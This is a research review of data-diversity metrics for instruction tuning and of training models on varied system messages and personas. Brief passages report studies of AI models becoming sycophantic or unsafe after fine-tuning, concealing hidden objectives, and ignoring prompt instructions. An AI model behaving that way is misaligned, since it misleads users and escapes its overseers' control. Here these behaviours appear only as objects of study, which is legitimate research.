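Quality and diversity tend to trade off against each other. In *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning*, Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023) selected training examples one at a time by a weighted sum of each example's quality rating and the amount it would add to the selection's facility location score. When they gave all the weight to quality, the selection was less diverse than a random sample. Comparisons between filtered and unfiltered datasets therefore mix the effects of quality and diversity.

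Selecting training data for diversity can improve a model's answers to hard prompts even when its average score barely changes. One study scored models by how often a judge preferred their answers to a reference model's, with 1 meaning as many wins as losses. Models trained on 10,000 examples from a large chat dataset scored 1.226 when the examples were selected for quality and diversity, and 1.224 when they were selected for quality alone. On the hardest tenth of the prompts, the scores were 1.280 and 1.175. With another training dataset, quality alone scored slightly higher on the hardest tenth (0.989 against 0.973), so diversity tends to help on hard prompts but does not always.

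Length can distort the correlation between diversity scores and model performance. Yang and colleagues found that short examples were often low quality and tended to be outliers in embedding space. Such examples raise a dataset's diversity score but make the trained model worse, so the team removed everything under 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). Long answers tend to have a lower mean pairwise distance, and model judges often give them higher scores, so a dataset of long answers could score low on diversity and high on the benchmark for reasons unrelated to diversity.

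Dataset size is the easiest factor to control. Larger datasets usually produce better models and score higher on size-dependent measures such as the Vendi score, so a study that mixed sizes would find a positive correlation between diversity scores and performance even if diversity had no effect.

### NovelSum and its 53 datasets

Yang and colleagues tested 11 existing measures and one of their own. They drew datasets of 10,000 examples from their large source, using methods that selected examples far from one another, sampled evenly from clusters, or chose at random. They also sampled other public datasets and made repetitive ones by copying a few examples many times. They trained LLaMA-3-8B on 53 datasets and Qwen-2.5-7B on 25. GPT-4 graded the trained models on two general chat benchmarks, MT-bench and AlpacaEval, and the team put the two results on a common scale and added them.

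Their own measure, NovelSum, adds up how much each text differs from the others, with extra weight on its closest neighbors. The calculation has four steps:

1. For each text j in the dataset, find its ten nearest neighbors in the full source and compute

> density of j = 1 ÷ sum of the distances from j to those ten neighbors

2. Adjust the cosine distance from text i to text j for that density:

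> adjusted distance = √(density of j) × distance from i to j

3. Rank the other texts in the dataset by their distance from i, with the nearest as number 1, and compute

> novelty of i = sum over all other texts j of (adjusted distance to j ÷ rank of j)

4. Add up the novelty of all the texts.

Suppose three other texts are at distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 from a given text, and all density factors are 1. The text's novelty is 0.2 + 0.5 ÷ 2 + 0.8 ÷ 3 = 0.72. Adding an exact copy of the text, at distance 0, moves the others down one rank and lowers the novelty to 0 + 0.2 ÷ 2 + 0.5 ÷ 3 + 0.8 ÷ 4 = 0.47. A plain sum of distances would stay at 1.5.

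The density adjustment is for subjects such as math and code, where many texts lie close together in embedding space but a model can still learn different things from them. If one text's region is four times as dense as another's, its distances get twice the weight.

The table gives the average of two correlations with performance, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation and the rank correlation.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
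|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Log-determinant | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Nearest-neighbor distance | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Sum of cosine distances | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cluster inertia | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Radius | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| Partition entropy | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The negative figures for the type-token ratio are weaker evidence against lexical measures than they seem. Yang and colleagues computed the ratio on 30 tokens from each text and averaged the results, so repetition between texts had no effect on the score. Datasets made of one text copied 10,000 times got the highest ratio of any dataset (0.887, averaged over three such texts). A compression ratio for the whole dataset would have detected the copying, but the 11 measures did not include one.

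Part of facility location's drop from 0.77 to 0.08 may come from a calculation problem. On Qwen, 5,000 random texts with two copies of each scored 3.57, while 10,000 different random texts scored 3.54, even though twice as many different texts should represent the source better. The scores also range only from 3.42 to 3.57, so small errors could change the ranking. The drop may also be partly real, because the selection that produced the best Qwen model consisted of texts far from one another. Such texts represent the dense parts of the source poorly, so this selection got the lowest facility location score.

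### How much the duplicated datasets contribute

Twenty-four of the LLaMA datasets contain deliberate copies, ranging from 5,000 texts with two copies each to a single text repeated 10,000 times. Models trained on very repetitive datasets perform badly, so a diversity measure can correlate strongly with performance largely because it gives those datasets low scores.

The Vendi score seems to predict performance better when a dataset of copied texts is included. The paper's summary table lists average results for nine kinds of dataset without copies and one with 100 copies each of 100 texts. Across the nine, the Pearson correlation between Vendi score and LLaMA's performance is below 0.6. Adding the tenth raises it above 0.8.

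NovelSum holds up much better, with a correlation of about 0.97 across the same nine. But four of the nine are samples from single public datasets, which may differ in quality as well as diversity. Yang and colleagues assume the quality differences are small. The Qwen results cast some doubt on this, because 100 texts copied 100 times produced a slightly better model than 10,000 different texts from Dolly (−0.43 against −0.49 on the combined scale), even though the Dolly texts are very likely more varied.

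The five remaining kinds all come from the same source, so they give the fairest comparison. NovelSum's correlation with performance across them is about 0.8, but this is based on only five points, with performance ranging from 1.05 to 1.32. The evidence that NovelSum can be used to choose the better of two reasonable datasets is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it can be used to identify a terrible one.

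Mean distance was insensitive to copies here too. The dataset of 100 texts copied 100 times had the same mean cosine distance as a random sample, 0.634, but the model trained on it performed far worse (−1.35 against 1.20). Nearest-neighbor distance was too sensitive to copies. It was practically zero both for 5,000 texts with two copies each and for 50 texts with 200 copies each, because every text in both datasets has an identical copy.

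### Settings and selection methods

NovelSum has several settings, and its advantage depends on them. Yang and colleagues varied them on LLaMA:

| Version of NovelSum | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.97 |
| 20 neighbors for density instead of 10 | 0.97 |
| No density adjustment | 0.91 |
| Euclidean distance instead of cosine distance | 0.90 |
| Division by the square of the rank | 0.81 |
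| Density without the square root | 0.76 |
| No division by rank | 0.55 |

Three of these variants of NovelSum scored lower than partition entropy, which reached 0.86. The comparison of settings used the same LLaMA experiments that produced the standard version's 0.97, so that figure is probably a little too high. The 0.90 on Qwen is a better guide to how NovelSum would perform elsewhere, although those datasets come mostly from the same source.

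Yang and colleagues also found that each measure gives higher scores to datasets selected by its own criterion. Selecting texts far from those already chosen raised the nearest-neighbor distance to 0.864, compared with 0.606 for a random sample. Selecting evenly from 1,000 clusters gave the highest partition entropy. LLaMA models trained on both kinds of dataset performed well (1.31 and about 1.32), but distance measures underestimated the cluster-based datasets, and partition entropy underestimated those selected for distance. The correlation for any measure therefore depends on which selection methods the researchers included. Without the cluster-based datasets, the distance measures would have correlated more strongly with performance.

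The same bias could affect NovelSum, but the team's last experiment provides stronger evidence than a correlation because it deliberately raised the score. The team selected 10,000 texts by repeatedly adding the one with the highest novelty. LLaMA models trained on this selection averaged 1.55, compared with 1.32 for cluster-based selection and 1.20 for random selection. This doesn't show that NovelSum itself caused the improvement, however, because the selection also had the highest mean distance and the highest Vendi score of any in the study.

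### G-Vendi: comparing what examples would teach

Two texts can be far apart in an embedding space and still teach a model the same thing. For example, a problem about sharing 12 jars of honey among 3 beekeepers and one about loading 12 crates onto 3 trucks have different topics, but both only require dividing 12 by 3. *Prismatic Synthesis* (Jung, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore compared examples by the changes they would cause in a model.

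During training, a model computes a loss for each example, which is higher the less probable the model considered the right answer. The loss gradient is a list with one number for every adjustable parameter in the model. Each number states how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. Training shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient is a record of what the example would teach. If two examples have gradients that point the same way, training on one also helps with the other:

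> improvement on B from training on A ≈ constant × (gradient of A · gradient of B)

G-Vendi applies the Vendi score to these gradients:

1. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, computes the gradient of the loss for each example's answer, given its prompt. It doesn't have to be the model that the developer wants to train.
2. The program scales every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
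3. It multiplies the gradient by a random matrix of 1s and −1s. This shortens the list from about half a billion numbers to 1,024 and roughly preserves the angles between gradients.
4. It computes the Vendi score with the dot products of the shortened gradients as similarities.

Suppose two division problems have identical gradients and a geometry problem has a gradient at right angles to theirs. The eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, so G-Vendi is 1.89. Three problems on any other topics would get the same score if their gradients were related in the same way.

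To test the measure, Jung and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate 1.5 million math problems with solutions, and as many examples of natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They drew 300 subsets of fixed sizes between 10,000 and 100,000, and trained a model on each. Quality was probably similar across subsets because all the examples for a task came from one pipeline. Random samples would have had nearly the same diversity, so they also built some subsets by sampling evenly from clusters and others by repeatedly adding examples similar to those already chosen. They used both gradients and embeddings to form the clusters and judge similarity, which reduces the advantage a measure gets from datasets built by its own criterion.

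They measured performance on seven unseen benchmarks per task, relative to the same model trained on the full pool. These are the rank correlations:

| Measure | Math | Language inference |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of two-word sequences | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Mean embedding distance | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Vendi score on embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Entropy of labeled math skills | 0.81 | – |
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |

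The embedding model was 14 times as large as the model that computed the gradients, so model size does not explain G-Vendi's lead. The embedding version still did well, particularly on language inference, so a developer who can't compute gradients could use it instead and lose only some accuracy. Labeling the skills in each problem also beat embeddings on math, which fits the earlier argument for tagging the property one cares about.

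The correlation depended somewhat on the choice of small model. On math subsets of 10,000, it was 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 0.77 with the Qwen version that had no instruction training.

Models trained on 10,000 varied math examples often outperformed models trained on 100,000 less varied ones on unseen benchmarks. Size mattered more on held-out problems from the two datasets used to seed generation, and diversity beyond a moderate level added little there. Correlations between diversity and performance that are measured only on problems like the seed data can therefore understate how much diversity helps on other problems.

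Jung and colleagues warn that G-Vendi works only when data quality is carefully controlled, and that it can't be used alone to choose between two datasets from unrelated sources. A dataset full of different wrong answers could have very diverse gradients.

### Many personas or many problems

The most relevant experiment for persona pools compares two sets of math problems. Jung and colleagues generated both with persona prompts, following the method of Ge and colleagues, and each prompt also included seed problems to imitate. DiverseReason used 10,000 seed problems and 100 personas, while DiversePersona used 100 seed problems and 10,000 personas. Each set contained 100,000 new problems. The team then drew smaller samples from the sets and trained models on them, with five runs per condition.

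| Sample | Performance on unseen tests | G-Vendi | Vendi score on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseReason, 10,000 examples | 54.77 | 63.22 | 22.03 |
| DiversePersona, 10,000 examples | 38.15 | 51.94 | 24.49 |
| DiverseReason, 50,000 examples | 63.48 | 103.63 | 30.79 |
| DiversePersona, 50,000 examples | 42.14 | about 88 | 31.16 |

At 10,000 examples, the embedding score was higher for the dataset whose model performed more than 16 points worse. The difference in embedding scores exceeded the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.89 and 0.45), so it isn't noise. At 50,000 examples, the embedding scores were too close to separate the datasets, but the performance gap had grown to 21 points. G-Vendi ranked the datasets correctly at both sizes. With 10,000 personas and few seed problems, the training data probably repeated the same solution methods with different people in the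 problems.

The experiment does not show that personas harm training, because DiversePersona had more personas but fewer seed problems, and the latter could account for the whole loss. A third dataset with many of both would have separated the two effects. In another experiment, which did use personas from Persona Hub, persona prompts gave better results than plain prompts below about 5,000 examples, but the two had reached the same plateau by 50,000 to 100,000. Jung and colleagues got past the plateau by keeping only new problems whose gradients fell into sparsely populated clusters.

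Varied personas may matter more for training a model to follow values than for training it on math. 12 divided by 3 is 4 whether a beekeeper or a truck driver asks, so a model loses nothing by ignoring the persona. When a model is trained to follow values, the persona or system message determines which answer is right. Changing "gentle" to "blunt" should change the answer to the same request, so the model may have to learn how answers depend on these descriptions. On this view, the user's request matters less than the persona or system message.

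I think a developer should accept the reply only for personas that actually call for different behavior.

Pool A's four speakers all want gentle, thorough answers, so adding thousands more like them would teach a model the same thing repeatedly, much as DiversePersona did. The reply is also an argument rather than an experimental result, since Jung and colleagues did not train a model to follow values.

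### Studies from 2026

Later work supports the view that repetition harms training, but it gives less support to diversity scores as a general guide.

Wang, Manole and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity-Diversity Metrics for Text*, report the highest correlation. They had GPT-4.1 write variations on problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and made seven datasets that differed in how many original problems they started from, between 0.1% and 10% of the set. They then scored each dataset against a reference set of variations on all the problems. With equal numbers of texts in both sets,

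> diversity = exp(−(M − C) ÷ S)

where C is the average distance from a text to the closest reference text, M is the average distance in the best one-to-one matching of texts with reference texts, and S is the average distance between two reference texts drawn at random. If the reference set has two texts at distance 1 and the dataset has two copies of one of them, then C = 0, M = 0.5 and S = 0.5, so diversity is e^−1, or 0.37. Closeness to the reference set gets its own score, exp(−C ÷ S), which is a perfect 1 here.

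Diversity had a correlation of 0.973 with the accuracy of a trained Llama-3.2-1B, while closeness had no significant correlation with it (−0.670, p = 0.099). But there were only seven datasets, and the team varied only the number of original problems. Any measure that rises steadily with that number would probably have correlated with accuracy about as well, so the result is better evidence that repetition harms training than that this diversity formula beats others.

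Liang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *DataPrep-Bench*, tried something closer to the choice developers often face, between public datasets that differ in many ways at once. They trained models on 8 to 14 datasets for each of six fields, including math, medicine and law. Existing diversity and quality scores either worked in only a few fields or changed from positive to negative correlations between fields and models. A measure of closeness to a target dataset did better, with the strongest average correlation in four fields:

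> distance² = average similarity within the dataset + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between them

Some of the candidate datasets were deliberately chosen from the wrong field, which favors a measure of closeness. A varied collection of legal texts won't teach a model much mathematics, but it can still get a high diversity score. With only eight datasets, a correlation also has to exceed about 0.71 to be statistically significant, so some useful measures may have missed the threshold. In finance and law, no measure predicted performance well.

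*Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) also found only limited correlations between a chest X-ray classifier's performance and diversity scores computed from the images or patient data alone. Correlations were higher for a score that used a reference set and for scores that measured diversity in meaning.

Two studies generated training data with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activity to push its output towards some property. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) used it to write examples of bad behavior for training safety classifiers. Stronger steering produced the behavior more reliably but usually made the texts less coherent and less varied. The team scored the data on how reliably the texts showed the behavior and how coherent they were, then added a measure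 of repeated phrases to the score. Adding that measure raised the score's correlation with classifier performance from 0.38 to 0.43 for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and from −0.05 to 0.27 for unfaithfulness to a source text, though coherence alone reached 0.60 for unfaithfulness. Based on 28 runs for each behavior, a diversity measure seems modestly useful alongside a quality score but a poor replacement for one.

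Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, steered models to write texts in 11 languages for training sentiment and topic classifiers. Diversity and classifier performance often rose together, but the team did not calculate a correlation, and in some of their results the two moved in opposite directions. When the prompt to Gemma 2 27B included examples, all six forms of steering lowered the embedding diversity of its texts by 3% to 6%, while the average classifier score rose by about 2 points. The comparison is loose because the classifier results use the best steering strength in each case, while the diversity figures are averages over all strengths.

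A diversity score can also correlate with something other than model performance. *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals* (2026) computes the mean pairwise distance between gradients and correlates it with the error in a quick estimate of a dataset's training value. Such a correlation could help a developer decide when to trust the estimate, but it wouldn't show whether diverse data trains better models.

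### Task scores are not behavioral diversity

The training outcomes in these studies are all task scores, based on correct solutions, correct labels or a judge's rating of general helpfulness. None measured behavioral diversity, which is how much a model's answers to the same request change with the persona or system message. A math problem has the same right answer for every user. Yang and colleagues used MT-bench and AlpacaEval to score how good each answer was, not to test whether the model would answer differently for someone with other values.

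A model could therefore rank first in such a study while ignoring system messages. Suppose one model gives the same polite, thorough answer under every system message and scores 8 out of 10 for general helpfulness. Another adapts to each message but scores 7.5 under the default one. The correlation test would count the first model's training data as better, and a diversity measure would look more accurate if it rated that data as more diverse.

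The four-step test would work for system messages if step 3 measured a different outcome. A developer could build several datasets from the same 10,000 requests, increasing the number of distinct behaviors specified in the system messages from 10 to 1,000 while keeping the teacher model and average answer length the same. After training a model on each dataset, the developer would measure the intraclass correlation and fidelity on new system messages. G-Vendi would be a natural candidate for the diversity score because it uses the gradient of the answer, and the answer should change when the system message does. But topic affects gradients as well as embeddings, so the developer should compute the score among examples that share a request.

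## Results from models trained on varied system messages and personas

The most direct way to test a pool of system messages is to train a model on it and then evaluate the model on messages it has never seen. Lee and colleagues did this in 2024 with Janus, a version of Mistral 7B trained on the Multifaceted Collection. Later studies tested parts of this idea with varied instructions, synthetic users and personas.

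### Tailored messages against default ones

Lee and colleagues took 315 requests from five existing benchmarks. For each request, GPT-4 Turbo wrote three new system messages, each with a reference answer and four scoring rubrics. Human reviewers checked the items, and the team discarded 24 bad ones, leaving 921. GPT-4 Turbo then graded each model's answers from 1 to 5 against the rubrics.

The team trained four versions of the model on the same requests to find out which part of the training data mattered. To get generic answers, they replaced each request's three tailored system messages with three default ones, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and had GPT-4 Turbo answer again.

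| Messages in training | Answers in training | Score on tailored messages (1 to 5) | General helpfulness, MT-Bench (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generic | 3.88 | 7.41 |
| Default | Generic | 3.87 | 7.53 |
| None | Tailored | 4.01 | 7.61 |
| Tailored | Tailored | 4.17 | 7.74 |

Training on tailored answers raised the score by 0.13 even though the model never saw the system messages behind them, and adding the messages raised it by another 0.16. The total gain is about as large as the gap between the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct on the same test (4.10 and 4.39), but nearly half of it came without training on system messages. One possible reason is that GPT-4 Turbo writes fuller answers when it has preferences to satisfy. Janus's answers are longer on average than those of Mistral Instruct or GPT-4 Turbo, and model judges often favor length. The team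 graded every answer three times but reports no repeated training runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would change if the model were retrained.

The test also measures more than whether a model follows the system message. When Lee and colleagues withheld the system messages at test time, Janus's score dropped only slightly. They reasonably call this robustness, but it also means Janus can score well without a description of what the user wants. Many of the rubrics probably reward qualities that suit almost anyone, such as accuracy. Mistral Instruct's score dropped much more without the messages, so the score does depend on them to some extent.

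GPT-4 Turbo wrote the training messages and answers, the test messages and the rubrics, and it also did the grading. Janus could therefore have scored well partly because it writes like its grader. But human judges also rated its answers as good as or better than Mistral Instruct's in 75.2% of comparisons, and as good as or better than those of an older version of GPT-4 in 66.4%.

The human reviewers also judged that 23.7% of GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers addressed the user's request but did not follow the system message. GPT-4 Turbo wrote Janus's training answers in much the same way, so although nobody checked them for this problem, about a quarter may have taught Janus to ignore at least part of the system message.

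Lee and colleagues measured behavioral diversity by the overlap in wording between a model's three answers to the same request, each written under a different system message. The average ROUGE-L was 0.23 for Janus, 0.26 for Mistral Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. The differences are small, and some of the variation may be chance, because the team did not collect several answers under the same message. Low overlap is also a poor guide to how well a model follows its system message. GPT-4 Turbo's answers overlapped the most, but it scored 4.35 on the tailored messages, well above Janus.

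### More messages for the same requests

Lee and colleagues also trained versions with one, two and three system messages per request:

| Messages per request | Training examples | AlpacaEval | FLASK | Koala | MT-Bench | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66,000 | 4.41 | 4.01 | 4.36 | 4.08 | 4.03 |
| 2 | 132,000 | 4.42 | 4.05 | 4.39 | 4.10 | 4.01 |
| 3 | 197,000 | 4.43 | 4.06 | 4.41 | 4.11 | 4.01 |

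The last row comes from the paper's main results because the paper's table on data size contradicts them, apparently through a copying error. That table gives 4.05, 4.39, 4.10, 4.17 and 4.24 for three messages. The first three numbers repeat the row for two messages, shifted one column to the left, and the other two are the average scores of Janus and of a variant of it.

With the corrected row, going from one message to three raised four scores by 0.02 to 0.05 and lowered the fifth by 0.02. It also tripled the number of training examples, so the gain may be due to the amount of data. Changing the base model from Mistral to Llama 3 8B made a larger difference on some benchmarks, such as FLASK, where the score rose from 4.06 to 4.40.

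One message per request already gives about 66,000 different messages, so the result doesn't show that variety is unimportant. Comparing 10 messages with 1,000 might give a very different result. It is more surprising that the model did about as well when it never saw the same request answered in two ways, since one would expect such contrasts to be the best way to teach a model to use the message.

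Contrasts did seem to help when Lee and colleagues used them more directly. They started with a model trained on a third of the data, which averaged 4.14. They then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one answer to another. The preferred answer was written for the given message, and the rejected answer for a different message about the same request. The average rose to 4.24, compared with 4.17 for the model trained on all the data without DPO. Since GPT-4 Turbo wrote both answers, the main difference was how well they fit the message. But DPO also adds training, so the contrast may not explain the whole gain.

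None of these runs varied the pool's measured diversity while keeping its size fixed. The Janus experiments show that tailored messages with matching answers work better than a handful of default messages with generic answers, but not how varied the tailored messages need to be.

### Instructions that never change in training

Lee and colleagues suspected that a model learns to ignore a system message that is always the same. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, tested a similar idea with instructions whose answers can be checked. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the training prompts, the four moves were called "up", "down", "left" and "right", but at test time they had new names, such as 1, 2, 3 and 4.

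One version of the training data used the same names for the moves in every example. In the other, each example used four randomly chosen words as the names and stated which word meant which move. The table shows the share of puzzles solved.

| Model and training | Original names | Letters | Numbers | Mixed symbols | Hardest puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, fixed names | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.19 |
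| Qwen, varied names | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Llama, fixed names | 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| Llama, varied names | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.12 |

The models trained on fixed names could still solve the puzzles. When the prompt specified numbers but the program accepted only the original words, they solved at least 90% because they ignored the instruction and used the original words. The models trained on varied names solved none, which is correct here because the prompt specified numbers.

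Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a card game where the prompt states the value of the face cards. When face cards were worth 5, Llama solved no games after training with a fixed value of 10, but solved 64% after training with varied values.

An improvement from 0 to about 0.9 is too large to be an accident, even though the team chose which checkpoint to report by its average test score. Variety did not make the models better at harder puzzles, so the benefit was specific to the part of the prompt that varied. The experiment covers only two games and compares only two levels of variety, none and a great deal. The prompts also differed in meaning, since the same word could stand for different moves. The result therefore supports varying what the instructions ask for, but it doesn't show that rephrasing one instruction would help.

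Training on answers that all share a trait can have the opposite effect. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models on questions from one field, such as law, with answers that were all sycophantic or all unsafe. They measured how often the models behaved that way in other fields. The rate in the training field closely predicted the rate in the new field, and for sycophancy the two were about equal. Training on a pool like Pool A, whose messages all call for gentle, thorough answers, might likewise make a model gentle everywhere. This is an extrapolation, because the study varied models and training settings but did not test messages that ask for the opposite trait.

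The content of a single system message can also change what a model learns from the same kind of answers. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit factual errors and tested whether they would then also admit to hidden objectives. Adding a system message that told the model to admit factual errors reduced this transfer, while a message that described a broadly honest persona increased it. A narrow message may teach the model to be honest only when it gets that instruction. A message that asked for dishonesty had little effect, although one theory predicted it would increase transfer the most, so it is hard to predict which messages will help.

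### Training on synthetic users

A developer can let the model infer a user's preferences from their past choices instead of stating them in a system message. *FSPO* (few-shot preference optimization; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3.2 3B to do this with synthetic users. The model sees a few choices, usually four or eight, that a user made between pairs of answers, and has to answer a new request to suit that user. Each synthetic user is a persona, and another language model makes the persona's choices.

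In the main task, with 1,500 personas, the judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 82.6% of the time for users and questions that were not in the training data. This rose to 90.3% when the model first wrote a description of the user. Giving the original model the user's actual persona worked about equally well (90.9%). In a study, 50 real people preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 68.2% of the time.

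Training on synthetic users can therefore carry over to real people, but it is less clear how much of the gain comes from personalization. IPO alone, the preference-training method the team built on, reached 72.4% on the synthetic users. If that version had no information about the user, as seems likely, about two thirds of the gain over 50% came from generally better answers. The human study did not include that comparison.

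Singh and colleagues argue that synthetic users must be both diverse and consistent, and they have good evidence that consistency was a problem. A persona that doesn't mention food doesn't determine whether the user would prefer a vegan recipe or a steakhouse, so the model that chose for it often gave different answers when asked again. The team added details to each persona until it determined the choices. The average entropy of the choices fell from 0.64, where many of the labels were close to random, to 0.13. A coin flip has an entropy of 0.69. A pool of short personas can look very diverse and still give a model little to learn from, because the personas don't determine the right answer.

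The evidence that diversity helps is weaker. The team lowered the average similarity of answers to the same question from 0.94 to 0.71 by asking for different viewpoints and using several models, but this doesn't measure the effect on the trained model. The win rate rose from 70.1% with a tenth of each user's data to 82.6% with all of it, but that experiment varied the amount of data per user, not how different the users were. The team also regenerated data when users disagreed too much, reasoning that a model can transfer what it learned from one user to another only if they have something in common.

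One of the smaller tasks included user types that were missing from the training data. The users wanted reviews of films and books that were positive or negative and short or long. With eight example choices, the trained model won 80.4% of comparisons for the types in the training data and 73.6% for the new types. The original model, given the same eight choices, dropped more, from 69.1% to 59.1%, so the trained model probably did worse on the new types because they were harder, not because the training transferred imperfectly. An experiment that omits value combinations from the training data needs the same kind of comparison with an untrained model.

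Other studies varied the number of users and mostly found that the gains level off. *P-GenRM* (2026) trains a reward model to predict which answer a user will prefer, using typical user profiles called prototypes. On a dataset of real people's preferences, its accuracy rose from 65.3% with no prototypes to 67.5% with 50, and was 67.2% with 125. The error margins were 0.6 to 0.8 points, so there is no clear difference between 50 and 125. *Hierarchical Multi-Persona Induction from User Behavioral Logs* (2026) trains a model to write personas from records of people's behavior. The personas improved noticeably as the number of training users rose from 100 to 500, but hardly at all between 500 and 1,000. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) got better reward models when it increased the number of users and the number of answer pairs together. In most such studies, adding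 users also adds data, so a gain can't be credited to the variety of the users.

### Probes trained on several personas

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, increased the number of personas while keeping the amount of data fixed. However, they trained probes, not the language model itself. A probe is a simple formula that predicts something from a model's internal activity, in this case how strongly the model would prefer a given task.

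Researchers gave Gemma 3 27B a persona, had it choose between many pairs of tasks, and calculated a preference score for each task from the choices. They fitted a probe to the scores and tested it on a persona left out of training. The average correlation between the predicted and actual scores was 0.49 when the probe was trained on 2,000 tasks from one persona, and 0.71 when the 2,000 tasks came from four personas.

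Gilg and colleagues selected the personas by their behavior. They asked 15 candidate personas and the default assistant to choose among the same 500 tasks, grouped the candidates by their preferences, and took one from each group. They treated two personas as redundant if their preferences correlated above 0.75. The final set includes a mathematician, a slacker, a contrarian and a villain. A developer could choose personas for a training pool in the same way, which avoids the weaknesses of text-based diversity scores.

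The experiment doesn't separate the number of personas from their variety, because it has no condition with four similar personas. Some personas were also much better to train on than others. Probes trained on the contrarian transferred best and those trained on the slacker worst, so using four personas may help partly because it avoids relying on one poor persona.

It is also unclear whether the result applies to personas trained into a model. When the team fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B to behave like a sadist, probes hardly transferred between the sadist and the default assistant (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). In a smaller Llama model trained on 11 characters, a probe from the default assistant did transfer better than a simple baseline for all 11. The rise from 0.49 to 0.71 is therefore a reason to expect that training on several personas helps a model handle new ones, but the experiment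 did not test this.

### An experiment that separates wording from values

None of these experiments measured a pool's diversity, varied it while keeping everything else fixed, and then tested whether the trained model follows new system messages. Such an experiment should vary wording and values separately, because they don't always change together. When *DALDALL* (2026) used 3 to 10 personas to rewrite legal search queries, adding personas made the queries more repetitive in wording but more varied in meaning.

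The simplest design has four kinds of pool:

| | Few value combinations | Many value combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Few phrasings | Repetitive in both respects | Like Pool B |
| Many phrasings | Like Pool A | Varied in both respects |

The experiment could then run as follows:

1. The developer defines five axes with three levels each, which gives 243 value combinations, and sets aside 43 of them for testing.
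2. Pools with many combinations use the other 200, and pools with few use 10. The 10 should include every level of every axis. Otherwise a model could fail simply because it had never seen a blunt answer.
3. For few phrasings, each level has one fixed sentence. For many, a model rewrites every message and adds irrelevant details, such as an occupation. A second model checks that the values have stayed the same.
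4. Every pool has 20,000 messages attached to the same 20,000 requests, and the same teacher answers them at about the same average length.
5. The developer trains a fresh copy of the same model on each pool and tests it on the 43 omitted combinations, with new phrasings and new requests.

Keeping the requests the same matters because personas can change them in several ways at once. *PIKA* (2025) reports that removing personas from its generator made the requests less diverse and easier. In Jung and colleagues' math experiment, the dataset with more personas also had fewer seed problems. The teacher's answers also need checking, because if a quarter of them ignore the system message, as in the reviewed sample from the Janus test set, the experiment partly measures the teacher's mistakes.

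The programs that Paglieri and colleagues evolved could supply the positions when a value space is too large to list every combination. *Training Prompt Matters* (2026) offers a way to study wording by itself, by fine-tuning a model on the same task under 21 prompts with equivalent meanings, one per run.

The main outcome should be fidelity on each axis, along with the intraclass correlation and any changes that the message didn't request. An average over the axes isn't enough because it can hide differences between them. For example, *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-3 strengthened the effect of persona attributes in 157 of 171 attribute-task combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks.

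It also helps to test new requests under familiar value combinations and report those results separately. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) makes the same distinction for reward models, between predicting further preferences of known users and predicting the preferences of new users. A model could do well on known users by memorizing 10 styles of answer.

Evaluations need two baselines, the untrained model and a model trained on the same requests with a default message. Without the second, a narrowing that any fine-tuning would cause could look like the effect of a bad pool. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirm across several models that fine-tuning narrows the range of outputs. They attribute this to forgetting and to the neglect of rare patterns in the training data. Xiao and colleagues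 also saw coverage fall after training on literary characters.

Suppose the average fidelity on the omitted combinations came out like this:

| | 10 combinations | 200 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Few phrasings | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Many phrasings | 0.54 | 0.82 |

In this invented case, covering more values raises fidelity by 0.20 with few phrasings and by 0.28 with many, an average of 0.24. Varying the phrasing raises it by 0.04 when few values are covered and by 0.12 when many are, an average of 0.08. With these results, a developer should spend most effort on values, and a lexical score would be a weak guide. Varied phrasing would still be worth having once the values were covered. If it turned out to help as much as coverage, the case against lexical measures would be much weaker.

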